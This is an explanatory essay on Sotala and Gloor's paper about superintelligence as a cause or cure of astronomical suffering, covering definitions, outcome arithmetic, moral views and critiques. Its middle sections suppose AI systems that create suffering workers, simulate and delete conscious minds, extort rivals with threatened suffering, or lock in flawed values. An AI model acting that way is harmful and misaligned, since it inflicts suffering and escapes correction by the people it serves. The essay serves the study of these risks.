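# Sotala and Gloor on superintelligence as a cause or cure for astronomical suffering

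## What is a risk of astronomical suffering, and what did the paper claim?

A risk of astronomical suffering, or s-risk, is the risk of severe suffering on a scale vastly greater than all the suffering on Earth so far. Sotala and Gloor (2017) thought some outcomes would be worse than human extinction, which most earlier writing on the dangers of advanced AI had treated as the worst case. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, they argued that s-risks are about as severe and as probable as risks of extinction, and that a sufficiently powerful AI could either cause such suffering or prevent it.

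Their argument uses four terms, the last two of which come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct fit human values or intentions. An existential risk, as Bostrom defined it in 2002, is a risk of wiping out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limiting its potential. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government could be one, but Sotala and Gloor think a superintelligence is the most likely candidate in the near term. An agency without rivals could prevent almost any outcome, but nobody could stop it if its goals were bad. A superintelligence in that position could therefore either cause astronomical suffering or prevent it.

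### The authors and their circle

Kaj Sotala came to the subject in high school through the Wikipedia article on the technological singularity, he recalled in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018). He worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, until its research became too mathematical for him. He then finished a master's degree in computer science, after which the Foundational Research Institute contacted him because it had noticed his writings. Lukas Gloor was already writing there on the ethics of suffering and on AI safety.

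The Foundational Research Institute was the research arm of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a German-speaking organisation within effective altruism, the movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Its researchers asked how humanity could best reduce suffering over the long term, and gave special moral priority to extreme suffering. Brian Tomasik, who had been posting essays on utilitarianism since 2006, was involved from the start. According to the *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, he ran a Facebook poll in July 2013 to name a new organisation for research on future suffering, and the institute began that month.

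Much of the 2017 paper's content had appeared earlier. Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) described advanced civilisations that simulate sentient creatures, run software processes that can suffer, or carry wild animals to other planets. He estimated about a 70% chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it reduced. This estimate excludes happiness, so it doesn't show whether the future would be good or bad on balance. Tomasik revised the essay until 2019, so parts of it may be newer than the paper. David Althaus and Gloor wrote *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) for the Center on Long-Term Risk, and credited Tomasik with essentially coining the term. They complained that "existential risk" lumps together futures with nobody in them and futures full of misery. Sotala and Gloor's pages on how a superintelligence might cause suffering reprint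 material that Gloor had put online in 2016.

The institute was small. When its parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation, opened a fund for reducing s-risks, the fund held $68,638, and Gloor and Tomasik were two of its three managers (*Launching the EAF Fund*). In March 2020 the institute, which had by then moved to London, renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk. Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) described the old name as "confusing and grandiose" for a group of its size. The staff put the word "suffering" in the tagline rather than the name because academics tended to associate it with charity and activism.

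### The empty column in Bostrom's grid

In 2002, Bostrom classified risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car, for example, is personal and endurable, while a death is personal and terminal. Existential risks were both global and terminal. When Bostrom revised the classification in 2013, he allowed for a further degree of severity, "hellish", but listed no concrete outcome under it, so a reader could still conclude that extinction was the worst that could happen.

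Sotala and Gloor fill the column in. Their version drops the local row:

| | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | A thinner ozone layer | Human extinction | A worldwide hellscape |
| Personal | A stolen car | Death | Long torture, then death |

Sotala and Gloor start with the suffering of a single person. Most people accept that some fates are worse than death, and there is some evidence for this beyond the extreme case of torture. In one survey of seriously ill hospital patients, a majority rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor concede that many of the patients were predicting how they would feel about conditions they had not lived through, but some people in such conditions do choose euthanasia where the law allows it. Since a life can be worse than no life, they argue, the same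 can be true of a whole civilisation.

The analogy shows that the top right cell makes sense, but it is less useful for judging how bad a mixed world would be. A person in agony has only one life to weigh, whereas a civilisation usually includes both happy and unhappy people, and somebody has to decide how to weigh one group against the other. The paper defines its terms largely to deal with that problem.

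### How much is astronomical?

The paper formally defines a risk of astronomical suffering as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, meaning far more than everything Earth's creatures have suffered so far. An outcome can meet this definition even if most people don't suffer, because if enough minds exist, the suffering of a tiny fraction of them is enough.

Sotala and Gloor use Bostrom's estimate that a single star might support 10^25 minds running on computers powered by the star. If one in a billion of those minds were in torment and the rest were doing well, 10^16 minds would still be in torment. That is about 100,000 times the number of humans who have ever been born, which is roughly 10^11.

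Comparing the number only with humans makes it look too large, because the definition covers all suffering on Earth, including that of animals. Suppose, for illustration, that 10^13 vertebrates have been alive at any time over the past 500 million years, and that each lived for a year. That makes 5 × 10^21 lives, and 10^16 no longer looks large. But a galaxy has something like 10^11 stars. At the same rate of one in a billion, a fully settled galaxy would hold 10^27 minds in torment, 200,000 times the number of those animal lives, even if all the animals had suffered severely throughout. Sotala and Gloor cite work suggesting that humanity could reach tens of millions of galaxies. The future could therefore meet the definition even with a generous count of animal suffering, provided that it holds that many minds. If civilisation stays on one planet, the definition becomes very hard to meet.

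### Three kinds of outcome

Sotala and Gloor use a deliberately crude calculus to judge when an outcome is worse than extinction. A mostly happy life scores +1, a mostly unhappy life scores −1, and never existing scores 0. They then define three types of outcome, and a future may fit more than one.

In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population at some point suffers so badly and in such numbers that its suffering vastly exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, more people at some point have predominantly unhappy lives than predominantly happy ones. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, this is true across everyone who will ever live, so no later improvement makes up the deficit.

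In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sotala described a world that fits only the first type. It has one galaxy's worth of people in terrible pain and 500 galaxies' worth of happy people. If the galaxies have equal populations, the happy people outnumber the suffering by 499 galaxies' worth. Under some value systems that world is better than an empty one, though Sotala expects nearly all of them to support rescuing the one galaxy.

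A world of 6 billion unhappy and 4 billion happy people scores −2 billion, which makes it a net suffering outcome. If conditions then improve and a trillion happy people follow, the sum over all lives is +998 billion, so the outcome is not pan-generational. If the same six-to-four split instead recurs for 10,000 generations, the total is 6 × 10^13 unhappy lives against 4 × 10^13 happy ones, so the outcome is pan-generational.

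| Future | Astronomical | Net | Pan-generational net |
|---|---|---|---|
| One galaxy in pain, 500 happy, in every generation | Yes | No | No |
| 6 billion unhappy and 4 billion happy, then a trillion happy | No | Yes | No |
| 6 billion unhappy and 4 billion happy, for 10,000 generations | Not at any one time | Yes | Yes |
| 300 galaxies in pain, 201 happy, in every generation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

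The second row shows that a net suffering outcome need not be astronomical. Six billion unhappy people are fewer than a tenth of the humans who have ever lived, so the outcome can count as "worse than nobody existing" on the crude calculus and still fall well short of being an s-risk. The third row has 6 × 10^13 unhappy lives, 600 times the number of humans ever born. That might well satisfy the general definition of an s-risk if the suffering is severe and only humans count, yet the suffering is not astronomical at any single moment. Sotala and Gloor mention in a note that one could add a pan-generational astronomical type for such cases, but decide that three types are enough.

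A more serious limit is that the scheme counts lives but ignores how good or bad they are. If 51 out of 100 people have lives slightly worse than nothing, at −1 each, and 49 have lives of great joy, at +100 each, the headcount makes this a net suffering outcome, although the weighted total is +4,849. With the signs reversed, 49 people live in torment and 51 are barely content, and the headcount is positive although the weighted total is −4,849. The scheme also ignores how long lives last. Suppose 4 billion happy people live for a century beside a population of 3 billion unhappy beings, who each live ten years and are then replaced by others like them. Happy lives are in the majority every day, but by the end of the century there have been 30 billion unhappy lives. If the century is all there is, the outcome is pan-generational net suffering without ever having been net suffering. Sotala and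 Gloor call the calculus simplified, and it does show that a future can have negative value, but it can't settle how a real future compares with extinction.

These types also bear on whether s-risks are a subset of existential risks. When asked, Sotala answered that it depends on what one takes humanity's potential to be. A world where most people suffer is plainly a failure of that potential, but a world where a small fraction suffers may not be. He thought cases of the second kind were closer to what the literature calls catastrophic risks, though far worse. Althaus and Gloor's 2016 article for the Center on Long-Term Risk gives a more extreme example, in which an event creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy, and they call this an s-risk but not an existential risk.

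### The later definition

Althaus and Gloor's article at first defined s-risks in almost the same way as the 2017 paper. By the August 2019 edit, it defined them as risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. Expected suffering here is the average amount across possible futures, weighted by their probability, counting only suffering that people's actions can affect.

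The later wording compares an event with expected future suffering instead of past suffering, so an event can be an s-risk under one wording and not the other. Suppose the expected future suffering that anyone can influence comes to 10^30 lives of torment. An event that added 10^20 such lives would add a billion for every human ever born, which makes it an s-risk on the 2017 wording. On the later wording it is too small to count, because it is only one part in ten billion of the expected total. If civilisation never leaves Earth and the expected total is only 10^12 lives, an event that added 10^11 could be an s-risk on the later wording alone, because it would be a significant share of that total without vastly exceeding anything in history.

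The change makes sense because the older definition would plausibly cover a future in which humanity settled a million planets and lived on each roughly as it does now, as well as a flourishing galactic civilisation with rare but terrible misfortunes. Calling such a future an s-risk suggests that somebody ought to prevent it, and few people think so. The later definition reserves the term for events that would matter to somebody trying to reduce as much suffering as possible.

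Under the newer definition, though, whether an event counts depends on beliefs about other events. If researchers became convinced that a separate and much larger disaster was likely, expected suffering would rise, and a risk could lose the label although nothing about it had changed. The article's own example also fits the newer definition less well. In a future of 10^35 happy beings, even a one-in-a-million rate of misery would mean 10^29 unhappy ones, and 10^25 more would make little difference. Sotala and Gloor's paper uses the older, fixed definition, and its claims should be judged by that.

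### Three conditions for taking a risk seriously

Sotala and Gloor hold that a risk is worth working on only if it meets three conditions. The outcome must be severe enough to deserve attention, it must have a reasonable probability, and work must be able to lower either its probability or its severity. People who compare causes usually call the last condition tractability.

The paper takes the conditions in that order. Sotala and Gloor begin with severity, asking how various moral theories would rank the three kinds of outcome. They then discuss the probability of suffering that might arise if no singleton prevents it, followed by that of suffering that a badly designed superintelligence might cause. Finally, they propose work that could begin at once, most of it in AI alignment.

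However, the conclusion is stronger than the conditions support. They require only that a risk be severe enough, probable enough and at all tractable. Sotala and Gloor claim that s-risks meet all three conditions, and infer that work on them is of "comparable magnitude in importance" to work against extinction. But two risks can meet the conditions and still differ greatly in severity, probability or tractability. Suppose that extinction had a probability of 10% and an s-risk a probability of 0.1%, and that a given effort would remove the same share of either. Both might count as reasonably probable, but the suffering outcome would have to be a hundred times worse than extinction for the effort to do as much good against it.

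## How could a superintelligence cause such suffering, or prevent it?

Sotala and Gloor begin with two ways an advanced civilisation could cause astronomical suffering without a superintelligence. Competition could favour miserable minds, and new technology could give cruel people many more victims.

### Suffering that nobody prevents

The competitive case concerns minds that run on computers, such as uploads, which are digital copies of human brains. An employer can copy the best worker of this kind millions of times. Bostrom pointed out that nobody knows whether happy minds are the most productive. Suppose that no employer wants anybody to be unhappy, but one upload in a thousand is anxious, and anxious uploads earn enough to multiply 2% faster than contented ones in each round of copying. After 500 rounds, the anxious uploads outnumber the contented ones by about twenty to one.

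The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about a society of uploads, expects them to work most of the time and still be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor answer that this outcome depends on economic pressure and well-being happening to coincide, which they often don't. For example, nearly everybody would gain if every country halved its military and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no country has an incentive to do it.

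Sotala and Gloor also think that undirected change tends to end badly. A good life needs many things to go right at once, so a random change is more likely to make it worse than better. Psychologists have found that, on average, people never fully recover from disability, widowhood or divorce, while the happiness gained from a marriage or a new job fades almost completely. This evidence matters less for digital minds, because their designers could change how they adapt.

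Cruelty could cause suffering on a vast scale even if relatively few people took part. The Romans watched gladiators for entertainment, and many people today still want criminals to suffer. With better technology, a society could keep prisoners alive indefinitely to keep punishing them, or heal a slave after every injury so the abuse could start again. Sotala and Gloor also imagine online games whose minor characters are sentient. Players of ordinary games already kill thousands of opponents. If a billion people each played a game with a thousand sentient victims, a single round would have 10^12 victims, about ten times the number of humans ever born.

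A singleton, meaning an agency without rivals, could stop both the anxious uploads and the cruel games if it had good values. A firm that refuses to run anxious uploads loses business to one that does, but a singleton has no competitors, so it could forbid them everywhere at no loss to itself. It could also shut down the cruel games if it could see what is happening on everybody's computers.

### Does distance defeat the cure?

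Émile Torres argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018 that no central power could govern a settled galaxy, and summarised the argument for the magazine Nautilus. As people spread to other planets, natural selection and deliberate changes to bodies and brains would split them into species that no longer understood or trusted one another. Each would arm itself, and its neighbours would mistake its defences for preparations to attack. On Earth, a state can stop this escalation because it holds a monopoly on force. But a signal takes about 20 years to travel between Earth and Gliese 581 d, one of the nearer candidates for settlement, and a ship at a quarter of the speed of light would need about 80, so police sent from Earth would arrive about a century after a call for help, too late to keep order.

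Torres also thought deterrence would fail. A victim couldn't tell which of perhaps billions of species had struck, and defences have often lagged behind weapons. Torres therefore wanted humanity to delay colonising space as long as possible.

The blog post *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) reconstructs this argument and objects that isolation should make war less likely, because colonies 200 light years apart share no resources to fight over. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objected that delays between neighbouring stars are comparable to those that ancient empires lived with, and that delays have some of the effects Torres feared only at the scale of a whole galaxy or beyond. He also dismissed Torres's galaxy-destroying weapons, because an attacker would have to convert more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy to scatter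 the stars of the Milky Way, and the scattering would take tens of millions of years.

These are good replies about war, but they do little to address cruelty. A colony at peace with its neighbours can still fill its computers with suffering minds, and its isolation protects it from anyone who might object. Torres expected that, among so many beings, someone would do this.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes that every probe sent to settle space carry a superintelligence that prevents rule violations on the spot. The short list of rules would include a ban on creating astronomical suffering. If all the copies kept the same goals, they would amount to a singleton however far apart they were. The scheme requires perfect reliability. In a galaxy of 10^11 stars, a failure rate of one in a billion would leave a hundred systems unguarded, each of which could support 10^25 minds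 on Bostrom's estimate. The superintelligences would also have to be ready before the first probe left.

### Workers that suffer

A superintelligence could also cause the suffering itself. To settle space, it would need vast numbers of robots and software agents. Sotala and Gloor call these workers suffering subroutines if they can suffer while doing their jobs.

Pain is a good way to control behaviour. An animal that burns itself pulls back at once and avoids the fire afterwards, and it can't decide to switch the signal off. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger explained that an engineer might want the same in a machine because it would reliably motivate the system across many kinds of task, and the system couldn't remove it. Metzinger expected suffering to become commercially attractive as soon as it helped AI systems learn faster.

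Sotala and Gloor suggest that pain may be the simplest solution to the problem, since it evolved in a wide variety of animals. The inference is weak, because evolution only modifies existing creatures, while a superintelligence could choose designs that evolution never reached. In *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016), Gloor thought it unclear whether such workers would perform best if they sometimes suffered.

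If they did, an indifferent AI would have no reason to spare them. Humans evolved empathy because their ancestors gained from cooperating, but a singleton has nobody it needs to cooperate with. Greater intelligence wouldn't make it care either. Tomasik points to brilliant people who know what farm animals go through and eat meat anyway. Factory farming at least has human opponents who work hard to reform it, as Sotala observed in his Future of Life Institute interview, but under an indifferent AI nobody with any power would object.

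Most of a superintelligence's workers might suffer at times and almost never feel joy. According to the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, negative emotions trigger specific responses, as fear triggers flight, while positive emotions such as joy encourage play, which builds an individual's skills, strength and friendships. An AI that provides for its workers and tries to stay in control could use the specific responses, but it would have much less use for workers who build up resources of their own.

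An AI can also care about suffering and still create it. Classical utilitarianism adds up happiness and suffering, giving them equal weight, and Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10^14 potential lives. Suppose a utilitarian AI takes this figure literally. It can launch now with workers that suffer, or spend a year designing workers that don't. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so waiting would lose 3 × 10^21 happy lives. If one miserable life cancels out one happy life, the AI should launch now unless it expects to create more than 3 × 10^21 miserable lives, which is 30 billion times the number of humans ever born.

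Gloor's report describes such an AI as uncooperative because it makes no concessions to people with other values. He thought an AI willing to compromise might avoid most of this suffering by giving up a modest share of the happiness it could otherwise create, perhaps no more than 15%. The 15% is only an illustration, but the example shows that the suffering is partly due to the AI's refusal to bargain.

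### Minds inside simulations

Mind crime is harm done to sentient beings that an AI simulates. To study human psychology, a superintelligence could simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in whatever situations interested it, and delete them afterwards.

A superintelligence might also replay the evolution of life on Earth, perhaps to estimate how common intelligent aliens are. If the replay included sentient animals, it would repeat hundreds of millions of years of wild animal suffering. A single faithful run would roughly double the suffering in Earth's history, and a thousand runs would multiply it a thousandfold. Gloor imagined planet-sized supercomputers running these replays, but the AI could pass the threshold for an s-risk without settling a galaxy.

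A well-meant plan could also lead to mind crime. The makers of the first superintelligence might tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy and let them do as they like there. Sotala and Gloor think this would practically guarantee that some people used their territory for cruelty. One such person would be enough to cause astronomical suffering, since a single star with 10^25 minds in torment would hold 2,000 times as many victims as the 5 × 10^21 animal lives in the earlier illustration.

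### Almost the right values

In a flawed realization, or near miss, the AI gets human values mostly right, but a flaw makes the result very bad. Sotala and Gloor worry about AIs that infer people's values from their behaviour and beliefs, or try to work out what people would value on reflection. Such an AI might learn values that its makers would be horrified to see fulfilled.

Sotala and Gloor give an example from Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because a half-anaesthetised woman might have "lascivious" dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI that gave such a value too much weight could let people suffer to uphold it, and an AI that learned the human desire to punish could go further and actively seek suffering. The Victorians eventually dropped their objection, but an AI that had learned their values and made them permanent would have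 prevented that change.

An AI whose goals are almost right can cause more suffering than one whose goals have nothing to do with people, which may fill the universe with objects that feel nothing. If an AI tries to fill the universe with feeling beings but is wrong about what is good for them, it could create vast numbers of miserable ones.

### Gloor's earlier typology

The 2017 paper groups these dangers by how the suffering arises. Gloor's report from the year before groups them by what went wrong when people built the AI:

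| Type | What went wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled AI gone bad | The AI has the goals its makers chose, but the goals are bad | Caring only about humans; punishing an outgroup; refusing to compromise; giving everyone a galaxy without rules |
| Near miss | The makers were careful but made a mistake | Multiplying miserable creatures; good values combined with faulty reasoning |
| Uncontrolled AI | The AI has goals that nobody intended | Suffering workers; replayed evolution; war with another superintelligence |

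The older scheme shows more clearly that controlling an AI isn't enough to prevent astronomical suffering. An AI can do exactly what its makers intended and still cause such suffering if the makers didn't care about some of its victims or wanted to hurt them.

Gloor also argued that uncontrolled AIs differ in how much suffering they would cause. In his examples, the AI creates suffering as a by-product of useful computations, such as doing research or managing its workers. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to keep these computations small, because any matter it uses for them can't become paperclips. An AI whose only goal is to protect one paperclip loses nothing by devoting whole galaxies to research and defence. Gloor concluded that an AI with easily satisfied goals might run far more of these harmful computations, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman.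 He included AIs whose goals concern only their own reward signal in this group.

But an AI with room for these computations would also need a reason to run them. The argument works if the AI keeps seeking slightly better odds that its paperclip will survive, since more research would always help a little, but it fails if the AI stops once the paperclip is safe enough. Gloor noted that such an AI might be easier to bargain with, and might then use its spare resources to make paperclips for somebody else.

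### Threats against those who care

Extortion differs from the other routes because the suffering is deliberate. A superintelligence could create suffering minds, or threaten to, until a rival meets its demands, but this works only if the rival cares about the suffering.

In an online debate about s-risks, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano concluded from this that the most likely reason for anyone to create suffering is that some other civilisation hates it. Somebody concerned only with suffering therefore can't assume that one more civilisation that hates suffering would reduce it. Wei Dai, another participant, found it just as plausible that such civilisations reduce total suffering, and wanted to keep humanity going until it could answer the question properly.

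Christiano's conclusion depends on how much suffering is deliberate and how much is accidental. He believed that deliberately maximised suffering would matter far more than suffering that arises as a side effect. Gloor, who also took part, expected most of the suffering from near misses to be accidental. If most suffering is accidental, a civilisation that hates suffering removes more of it than it attracts.

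An AI that cares about suffering can be extorted by threats to cause it. In discussing fallback goals, Sotala and Gloor accept that in a world with several superintelligences, an AI whose goal was to reduce suffering would give the others an incentive to create it. Its best defence is a reputation for never giving in. If an extorter would gain 100 units from a successful threat and lose 1 by carrying it out, the threat is worth making whenever its chance of success exceeds about 1%. The AI would therefore have to be almost certain to refuse, its rivals would have to believe this, and if one of them tested it, it would have to let the victims suffer. A singleton avoids the problem as long as it meets no aliens, because nobody else can threaten it.

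### Can a machine suffer?

Suffering subroutines and mind crime both assume that a computation can be conscious and feel bad. If no computation can, simulated people feel nothing and software workers can't suffer, although an AI could still breed biological workers. Flawed realization depends less on this assumption, since its victims might be biological. Sotala and Gloor leave open whether computations can suffer. They explain that if very simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI will create huge numbers of sufferers without trying, but if suffering requires something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, it may be much rarer.

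Metzinger proposes four necessary conditions for suffering. The system must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. It must have states that it wants to end. And those states must be "transparent", which means that the system experiences them as simply real and can't recognise them as representations it has produced itself. A machine that fails any one condition can't suffer, so engineers would need to block only one. Metzinger doesn't claim that the four together are sufficient.

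The last condition suggests a way to keep the usefulness of pain without the suffering. A machine might register damage and avoid it, while recognising the signal as a mere representation. Metzinger cites work by Agarwal and Edelman, who thought this possible in principle but expected it to need more computation. That extra computation is crucial to Sotala and Gloor's argument, because an AI indifferent to suffering will choose pain if painless control takes even slightly more resources. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) doubts that anything could do the job of pain without subjective suffering. Even then, an AI could avoid the problem by using workers that aren't conscious, if such workers are good enough.

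Metzinger wants a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that nobody should risk a dramatic and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. Since no good theory of consciousness or suffering exists, nobody can calculate that risk, and he therefore considers it unethical to take. He would shorten or extend the ban as knowledge improved.

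*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls the argument unsound as it stands and traces it to a category error. It describes Metzinger as predicting an explosion of human-like suffering, but his paper is more cautious. He treats artificial consciousness as a possibility nobody can yet confirm or rule out, and says machine suffering might be quite unlike ours.

Metzinger himself raises a harder problem for the ban. To design machines that can't suffer, researchers need to know what suffering is, and the research needed to find out might produce the first machine that suffers. That knowledge would also help anyone who wanted to create suffering on purpose.

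## Are these risks as grave and as likely as extinction?

Sotala and Gloor claim that s-risks are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability, but the two comparisons hold for different outcomes. A vast future in which a small minority suffers terribly is fairly plausible, though many moral views rank it above an empty one. Almost everybody would prefer extinction to a future in which most people suffer forever, but there is much less reason to expect that future.

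### How moral views rank the outcomes

Classical utilitarianism gives happiness and suffering equal weight, so Sotala and Gloor conclude that a classical utilitarian would want to avoid astronomical suffering but might accept it in exchange for a larger amount of happiness. Such a utilitarian might also accept a net suffering outcome if enough happy people came later. Only a pan-generational net suffering outcome is unacceptable to them under all circumstances, because happiness never outweighs the suffering.

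Other theories that add up the good and bad in people's lives give similar answers. They may value satisfied preferences or human flourishing instead of pleasure, but people in torment seldom flourish or get what they want. Rights-based theories needn't add up good and bad. Their supporters might object to astronomical suffering because people and animals have a right not to suffer needlessly, or because a mind that can't escape its suffering has lost any meaningful autonomy. Sotala and Gloor don't work out whether such a violation would be worse than everyone's death.

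They also describe four intuitions that give suffering more weight and could fit many moral theories:

- Helping somebody matters more the worse off that person is. Philosophers call this prioritarianism.
- Making existing people happy matters more than creating new happy people. Given a choice between helping a million people in pain and creating ten million happy ones, a person with this intuition helps the million.
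- No amount of happiness can make up for torture-level suffering.
- Happiness is only the absence of suffering. On this view, which has roots in Buddhism and Epicureanism, pleasure is useful because it takes people's minds off thirst, boredom and worry, but it isn't good in itself.

A prioritarian can still accept a galaxy of tormented beings if there are enough galaxies of happy ones, though they will require more of these than someone who gives no priority to the worse off. But someone who sees no value in creating happy people has no reason to count extinction as worse than the deaths of everyone alive, so they will consider almost any astronomical suffering worse than extinction.

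Sotala and Gloor say in a note that they leave out opposing intuitions because they only want to show that many people would find s-risks important to avoid. They do show that, but to show that s-risks are as severe as extinction, they would have to weigh the opposing intuitions too. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sotala conceded that there are good arguments against the torture intuition and cited an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord.

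### The case against putting suffering first

In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord argues against the view that the right act is always the one that leads to the least suffering, with happiness counting for little or nothing. He repeats R. N. Smart's old objection that a thorough negative utilitarian would destroy the world, even violently, because this would cause less suffering than it prevented.

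Ord challenges the torture intuition by imagining a long series of pains, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If agony is infinitely worse than a pinprick, then some barely noticeable increase in pain must make things infinitely worse, which is hard to believe. If there is no such jump, agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. A happy year can outweigh a pinprick, so enough happy years can outweigh agony.

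A finite number can still be enormous, though. If the row has 100 steps and each step doubles the badness, agony is 2^100, or about 10^30, times as bad as a pinprick. In a galaxy where one mind in a billion is in agony and the rest are happy, the happy minds outnumber those in agony by only about a billion to one. So somebody could accept Ord's argument and still think that galaxy much worse than an empty one.

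Ord puts most weight on another argument. People often accept pain for pleasure, for example when they sprint for a bus to reach the theatre. Suppose everybody wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness. If suffering counts more than twice as much as happiness, it would be wrong to let them, even though they would all be better off. This is a strong objection to overriding people's choices about their own lives. But the victims in an s-risk aren't making that trade, because they suffer and somebody else gets the happiness.

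Knutsson (2016) complained that Ord's essay makes strong claims without caveats or references to work that challenges them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord’s “Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian”* adds that the essay misrepresents Karl Popper, whose remarks on suffering inspired negative utilitarianism.

Paul Christiano raised a different difficulty in the online debate about s-risks. Most people want to go on living even at some risk of extreme pain, which suggests that life is worth the risk. Suffering-focused utilitarians tend to dismiss this evidence, because evolution would have given animals a wish to live whether or not their lives were good. But evolution also gave animals their aversion to intense pain, so if an evolutionary origin discredits the wish to live, it discredits the aversion too. A defender could reply that agony feels bad in itself,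 whatever its origin. That is a good reason to think pain is bad, but it doesn't show that pain matters more than joy, which also feels good in itself.

Evolution may also explain why the worst human experiences seem stronger than the best ones. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out that an animal can die within minutes and lose all its chances of reproducing, but can't gain anything comparable in the same time. The selection pressure for intense pain was therefore stronger than for intense joy. Designed minds wouldn't have this history, and might be capable of joy as great as the worst misery.

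### Who bears the risk?

In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) asks who imposes a risk on whom. It is acceptable to put pedestrians in slightly more danger by driving a badly injured person to hospital less cautiously than usual, but not to endanger them just to make another person's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls such extra pleasure a pure benefit because it doesn't reduce anything bad. He thinks imposing a risk of extreme harm for a pure benefit is especially hard to justify if the people at risk haven't consented and somebody else benefits.

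In his view, settling space to create happy lives fits this description. Nobody can ask future people for consent. The people who would suffer in a terrible future are also not the ones who would be happy in a good future, because such different futures would have different inhabitants.

Knutsson separates the deaths and suffering of people alive at extinction from the absence of future happy people. The deaths and suffering are disasters for each person, so ten billion deaths are worse than ten million only because there are more of them. The absence of future happy people is, in his view, not a disaster, just as a lifeless planet is not one. On this account, extinction today would mean about 8 billion personal disasters. If one in a billion of the minds around a single star were in torment, there would be 10^16 such disasters, more than a million times as many.

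Much depends on how one judges that lifeless planet. Someone who thinks an empty universe would be a tragedy will see the missing future as a real loss, and preventing that loss is then more than a pure benefit. Knutsson doubts that anything has positive value, but he says his analysis doesn't merely apply the idea that nothing does. His point about consent holds even for people who value future happiness, but they would have to weigh it against everything extinction would take away.

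### What history says about the odds

Bostrom thought in 2003 that a civilisation able to settle space could probably also make its people's lives worth living. Sotala and Gloor reply that being able to do something doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it. They point out that an estimated 795 million people go hungry while a third of all food is wasted. Better ships made it possible to carry close to 12 million Africans into slavery. In 2012, in an age of factory farms, people slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food.

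These examples show that technology can help cause suffering on a huge scale even if nobody wants suffering for its own sake. They are weaker evidence about how often this happens, since Sotala and Gloor chose cases that went badly. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sotala saw no consistent trend towards less suffering once farm animals are counted. But DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* cites encouraging trends, including better health, rising life satisfaction and moral concern for more kinds of beings.

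Sotala and Gloor's general reasons to expect trouble are that incentives are badly aligned and that many things must go right for a life to be good. They call the second reason the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's remark about happy families. They also cite Roy Baumeister and other psychologists, who concluded that "bad is stronger than good", meaning that bad experiences affect people more than good ones do.

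The Anna Karenina principle makes an excellent future less likely, but it doesn't make a hellish one likely, because a future can also fail by having nobody in it. The psychological evidence is mixed. Sotala and Gloor mention a study of slum dwellers in Calcutta who were more satisfied with their lives than one might expect, including a mother who had lost two daughters but took joy in her surviving son. They add that being satisfied with life is different from being free of negative feelings, and they leave the question open.

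Sotala and Gloor also report two counterarguments. One is Ben West's, that people are "not evil, just lazy". He argues that they keep animals in factory farms because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, so they would stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper, just as machines reduced the demand for slaves. West admits that efficiency could also lead to suffering, for example in games with sentient characters. His argument is reassuring only if the cheapest technology turns out to be painless, and nobody knows whether the cheapest digital workers would suffer.

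Carl Shulman argues that if arranging matter to produce as much pleasure as possible takes the same resources as arranging it to produce as much suffering as possible, a slight preference for pleasure could make total happiness exceed total suffering. Suppose a civilisation spends 99 of its 100 units of resources on ordinary activities that produce one unit of net suffering per unit of resources. It spends 0.9 on pure pleasure, at 1,000 units of happiness per unit of resources, and 0.1 on pure suffering at the same rate. The total is −99 + 900 − 100, or +701, although nearly everything the civilisation does causes suffering.

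If Shulman is right, net suffering outcomes are therefore less likely, unless a singleton without compassion prevents anyone from creating the pleasure. Astronomical suffering could still occur, as it does in this example. Sotala and Gloor note that the same technology makes such suffering more likely, because someone could create it deliberately to extort those who care about it.

### Do many unlikely routes add up?

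In an article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor accept that each route to astronomical suffering may be improbable, but argue that at least one may still be fairly likely. Psychologists have found that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen, and sometimes even rate it below the chance of one of those events alone.

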